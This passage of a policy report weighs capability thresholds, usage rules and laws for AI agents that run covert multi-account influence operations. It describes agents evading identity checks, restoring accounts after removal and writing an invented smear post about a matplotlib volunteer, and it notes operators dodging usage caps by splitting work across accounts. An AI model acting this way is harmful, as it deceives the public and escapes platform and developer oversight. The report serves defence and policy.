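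### Five candidate thresholds

Thresholds for multi-account operations could be based on several abilities. Published proposals and tests cover parts of each ability, but none goes as far as the measures and controls in this table.

| Ability | Possible measure | Control that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts past identity checks | Share of sign-ups completed on sites that agreed to the test, scored separately for each kind of check | A cap on automated sign-ups, with checks on customers who need more |
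| Running accounts with little supervision | Convincing accounts kept going per hour of human work | Monitoring across all of a customer's sessions |
| Recovering after removal | Share of accounts and contacts restored within a week without help | Incident reports between platforms and developers |
| Changing beliefs or behaviour | Difference from a control group, measured again after a month | Limits on political persuasion, delayed release of weights |
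| Acting without an operator | Days of useful work without a human message | Forced pauses and an owner whom others can reach |

### Opening accounts past identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench is the closest published test of this capability, because its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks. A threshold would need a separate score for those checks, because the institute's overall average doesn't show how well an agent does on them.

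The threshold should also reflect what operators can already buy. A ready-made account on X costs about 1.3 cents, so an agent that could open one would give an operator very little uplift (how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it). An agent that could pass a bank's checks under an invented name would give much more. The threshold therefore makes more sense for payment and identity checks than for ordinary social media sign-ups.

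Few customers need an agent to open more than a handful of accounts on one site, whereas the consultant needs 200. A developer could set a cap of, say, five accounts per site and require proof of identity from software testers and others who have a good reason to exceed it. An operator could get around the cap by using several customer accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did to avoid Anthropic's usage limits. The developer would then have to check more of its customers, which would reduce privacy in some of the same ways as identity checks on social media.

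### Accounts run per hour of supervision

In the earlier estimate for 1,000 accounts, staff who typed every message could run ten accounts per hour of work. Staff who only approved messages could run 120, and agents with one hour of supervision a day could run all 1,000. The number of accounts per hour of human work would quantify the "minimal human oversight" in Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' definition of an AI swarm. It also measures uplift directly, because it can be calculated for an operator without AI.

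The ratio is misleading without a minimum standard of quality. Fox8 would score very well on accounts per hour alone, even though its bots posted ChatGPT's refusals. Researchers would have to count only accounts that people could not tell from real users and whose posts stayed consistent for a month. Fox8 would fall below a threshold of 100 such accounts per hour, which is ten times what people can manage by typing, but a competent network of agents might reach it.

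To enforce this, a developer would have to look for a customer who writes in hundreds of first-person voices about one subject, because a single message, such as a friendly comment about trams, is harmless. Game studios and novelists also write in many voices, so this pattern is better grounds for a human review than for an automatic ban, although even a review means that someone reads a customer's private work.

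### Recovery after removal

A test of recovery should count contacts as well as accounts, because a script can activate the next account on a list but can't rebuild a persona's relationships. On a simulated platform with moderators, like Anthropic's, researchers could delete half of an agent's accounts on the tenth day and count how many accounts and contacts it had restored a week later. OpenAI's phrase about "active countermeasures" shows that it already regards this kind of resilience as dangerous, at least in far more capable models.

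At present, an agent's model keeps running when a platform deletes the agent's accounts, and a developer's ban on the operator does not remove those accounts. Companies warn one another but decide for themselves what to share. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners when it considers that appropriate, and OpenAI's tips led both Anthropic and Meta to act.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic activity, with a process for correcting mistakes. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that would collect evidence and publish verified incident reports. These reports would also help against operators who use open-weight models. The obstacle is that platforms may profit from the engagement fake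 accounts create. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues would therefore put pressure on platforms' income, for example by removing those that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores.

### Measured effect on people

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also want AI companies to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". DeepMind's experiments show how such a test could work, but the result would depend heavily on the situation. When Velez and colleagues tested arguments about basic income, one open argument moved support by 21 points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1. Under a 5-point threshold, the open chatbot would have counted as dangerous and the covert one as safe.

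A test for covert accounts would have to use a social media feed, where people can scroll past a persona. It would also need one group that met a single persona and another that met 20 personas who agreed with each other, because extra accounts create the appearance of a crowd. Comparing DeepMind's three groups can't separate the effect of a single persona from the effect of an apparent crowd.

Limits on persuasion also restrict more useful applications than limits on fake identities do. The skill that helps a fake persona argue against a tram line also helps a doctor's chatbot persuade patients to take their medicine. Delaying the release of a model's weights, the parameters that people would download, would be easier to justify if the model were much more persuasive than anything already available.

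### Action without an operator

Microsoft already has a threshold that could cover the consultant's agent, although the threshold doesn't mention accounts. A model has a medium level of "advanced autonomy" if it can do tasks that take a person a few hours but needs human help with complex errors. It reaches the high level if it can do several days' worth of general work and correct such errors itself. Microsoft then requires further review and safeguards before release. Because the threshold would apply equally to an agent that did bookkeeping for a week, Microsoft can use it to identify a model that needs attention but not to decide which controls would stop fake accounts.

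An agent's ability is also a poor guide to whether anyone is supervising it. The owner of the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer simply left it running, and any owner can do the same with an agent that can work for days. A suitable control would stop such an agent after a set time unless its owner confirmed that it should continue. But OpenClaw's users could probably remove a pause built into the program, and the owner in the matplotlib case switched between several companies' models, so no single provider could have enforced one.

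OpenAI's definition of loss of control covers harm that agents do by themselves only when the same conduct by a person would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. It would not cover an agent's blog post full of invented details about a volunteer.

### Whether to regulate the model or its use

Developers can test a model before anyone misuses it, and a single safeguard then applies to every operator who uses it. A threshold also commits a company before it knows which product a delay would affect. OpenAI might have been slower to pause work on Astra if it had first had to decide whether hacking ability mattered.

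The case against capability thresholds starts from how influence operations succeed. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute the harms to platform design, commercial incentives and governance. Microsoft argues that the risks of persuasion often come from where and how people deploy a model, and OpenAI's preference for monitoring rests on a similar view.

The cases Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed mostly support this. The operations that spread furthest had a radio station, real editors or a forged email, and none of those needed an autonomous agent. A threshold for autonomous operations would have missed most of the fifteen cases. A threshold low enough to include them would cover any model that can write a decent paragraph.

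Rules on use avoid this problem because they apply to weak and strong models alike. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, OpenAI prohibits customers from building AI personas for covert influence operations and from creating fake social media profiles. fox8 would have broken that rule with a model from 2023. But a rule on use works only when the developer notices a violation, and the dating-app studio had already put its personas in touch with at least 25,000 people. Such rules also don't commit a developer to spending any particular amount on looking for violations.

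A threshold could determine which controls a developer must apply, rather than whether a model may be released at all. If a model without refusal training reached a published score on Anthropic's campaign test, its developer would have to monitor bulk users across sessions and verify their identities. Weaker models would get ordinary monitoring. This would keep the controls on use, which most of the evidence supports, and give outsiders a commitment they could check.

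### Open-weight models

All of these controls assume that the developer can still see or stop the user, which isn't true once someone has downloaded the model. One well-equipped server could then run a large network. At the 15,000 tokens per account per day assumed earlier, 1,000 accounts would use 15 million tokens a day, or about 174 a second. Strict thresholds for closed models might mainly inconvenience honest customers while covert operators switched to open ones.

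Open models also weaken the thresholds that developers set for closed ones. Google DeepMind may accept a risk partly because a comparable public model has weaker safeguards, and Microsoft compares a model's uplift with what open-weight models already provide. This is reasonable for each company, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally capable one. Across the industry, though, this practice allows the least careful developer to lower everyone's standards. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to act alone, warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

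A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for six months before releasing its weights, watch how operators misuse it, and warn platforms what to expect. The delay would help only if no other company released an equally capable model in the meantime. The best open models already trail the best closed ones by some months, so platforms have some warning even without a formal delay.

Many operators never download a model. The Israeli for-hire network that Meta removed sent its comments through a commercial AI platform. A company that hosts open models can check customers and monitor use just as OpenAI can. These measures would catch operators who use hosted models for convenience, but not a state agency that runs models on its own servers.

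Governments could also require tests before release. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from its rules, but PPC Land reports that the exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. Applying these rules to developers outside Europe is difficult. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies with the Code in November 2025, it listed safety frameworks for five and none for the other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are all Chinese. Even if such a company withdrew a model from the European market, copies elsewhere would still work.

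A ban on open weights would also have drawbacks. Researchers have used open models to simulate influence campaigns, and a dissident may have good reason not to send prompts to a company that a government could compel to hand them over. The evidence so far of harm from fake accounts is too weak to justify a ban on these grounds alone. Testing before release and a short delay for models that pass an operation-level test would have far smaller drawbacks. Neither fully answers the objection, because any control on a downloadable model eventually stops working, leaving only controls on accounts, phone numbers, payments and people.

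### Laws on operators and bots

US law applies directly to some operators. In July 2024 the Department of Justice disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm whose AI-generated personas included some posing as Americans. The Regulatory Review's August 2026 overview, *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, reports that the department has pursued foreign bot operations under sanctions and money-laundering laws, and has charged foreign operatives under the law on foreign agents. These cases don't depend on how autonomous the software was. But prosecutors have to identify an operator first, and they can seldom arrest one who works abroad.

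Election law covers less. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign content and said only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. Its authority here covers candidates and their agents, but not political action committees, foreign states or private firms that run personas from abroad.

Several states require operators to disclose bots. As enacted in 2018, California's law forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The law sets a low threshold for human supervision, since an account counts as a bot only if all or nearly all of its posts are not the result of a person. It might not cover the tram consultant, because a council's decision about a tram line isn't an election, and because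 she could argue that her 600 messages a day were the result of a person if she spent an hour and forty minutes approving them all.

The Regulatory Review argues that disclosure laws written for crude spam bots offer limited protection against systems that can evade detection. Operators who lie about who they are will presumably not label their accounts. The laws may still help once someone has identified the operator, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any particular post was false.

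Even these laws face federal opposition. In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review counts bot-disclosure laws among the task force's targets. In March the White House recommended against creating a federal body to regulate AI and favored leaving the matter to existing agencies. Any new federal law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which broadly protects anonymous political speech. A ban on hiding automation is easier to defend than a ban on anonymity, but a court would still ask whether the ban discouraged real people from speaking.

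The EU puts more of the burden on platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess risks such as information manipulation every year and to give approved researchers access to data. The AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. The duty to assess risks applies even when nobody can find the operator, so it suits covert networks better than a label that the operator is supposed to add.

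### The case for using such agents offensively

Some people in US defence circles want their government to use these agents. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary by Yayboke for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States concentrates too much on defence while its rivals attack. He thinks choosing whom to reach, and when, matters as much as the message. In his proposal, some agents would map the influential sources in a country with a censored internet, and people would verify the list. Other agents would then collect and analyse what those sources published, suggest when and where to send a message, and perhaps write it.

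Yayboke says the United States should not use the tools at home, their content should never encourage harm to civilians, and people should have several points of control. But he also writes that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who won't restrain their own operations.

The proposal is strongest on research, because agents could speed up the slow work of finding out what people in a closed country read without deceiving anyone. It is much weaker on influence. Yayboke gives no evidence that better timing would change foreign opinion, and the stealth experiment on basic income is a reason to expect small effects. He is also chief operating officer of the AI company FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the subject.

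The limit on domestic use would be hard to keep, because a persona that posts in English or Spanish on a global platform will reach Americans, whatever its operator intended. Platforms also have no good reason to exempt government personas from removal. In 2022, Meta removed a covert network that it linked to people associated with the US military. If the government's agents had to evade Meta's detectors, officials would have less reason to help Meta improve them.
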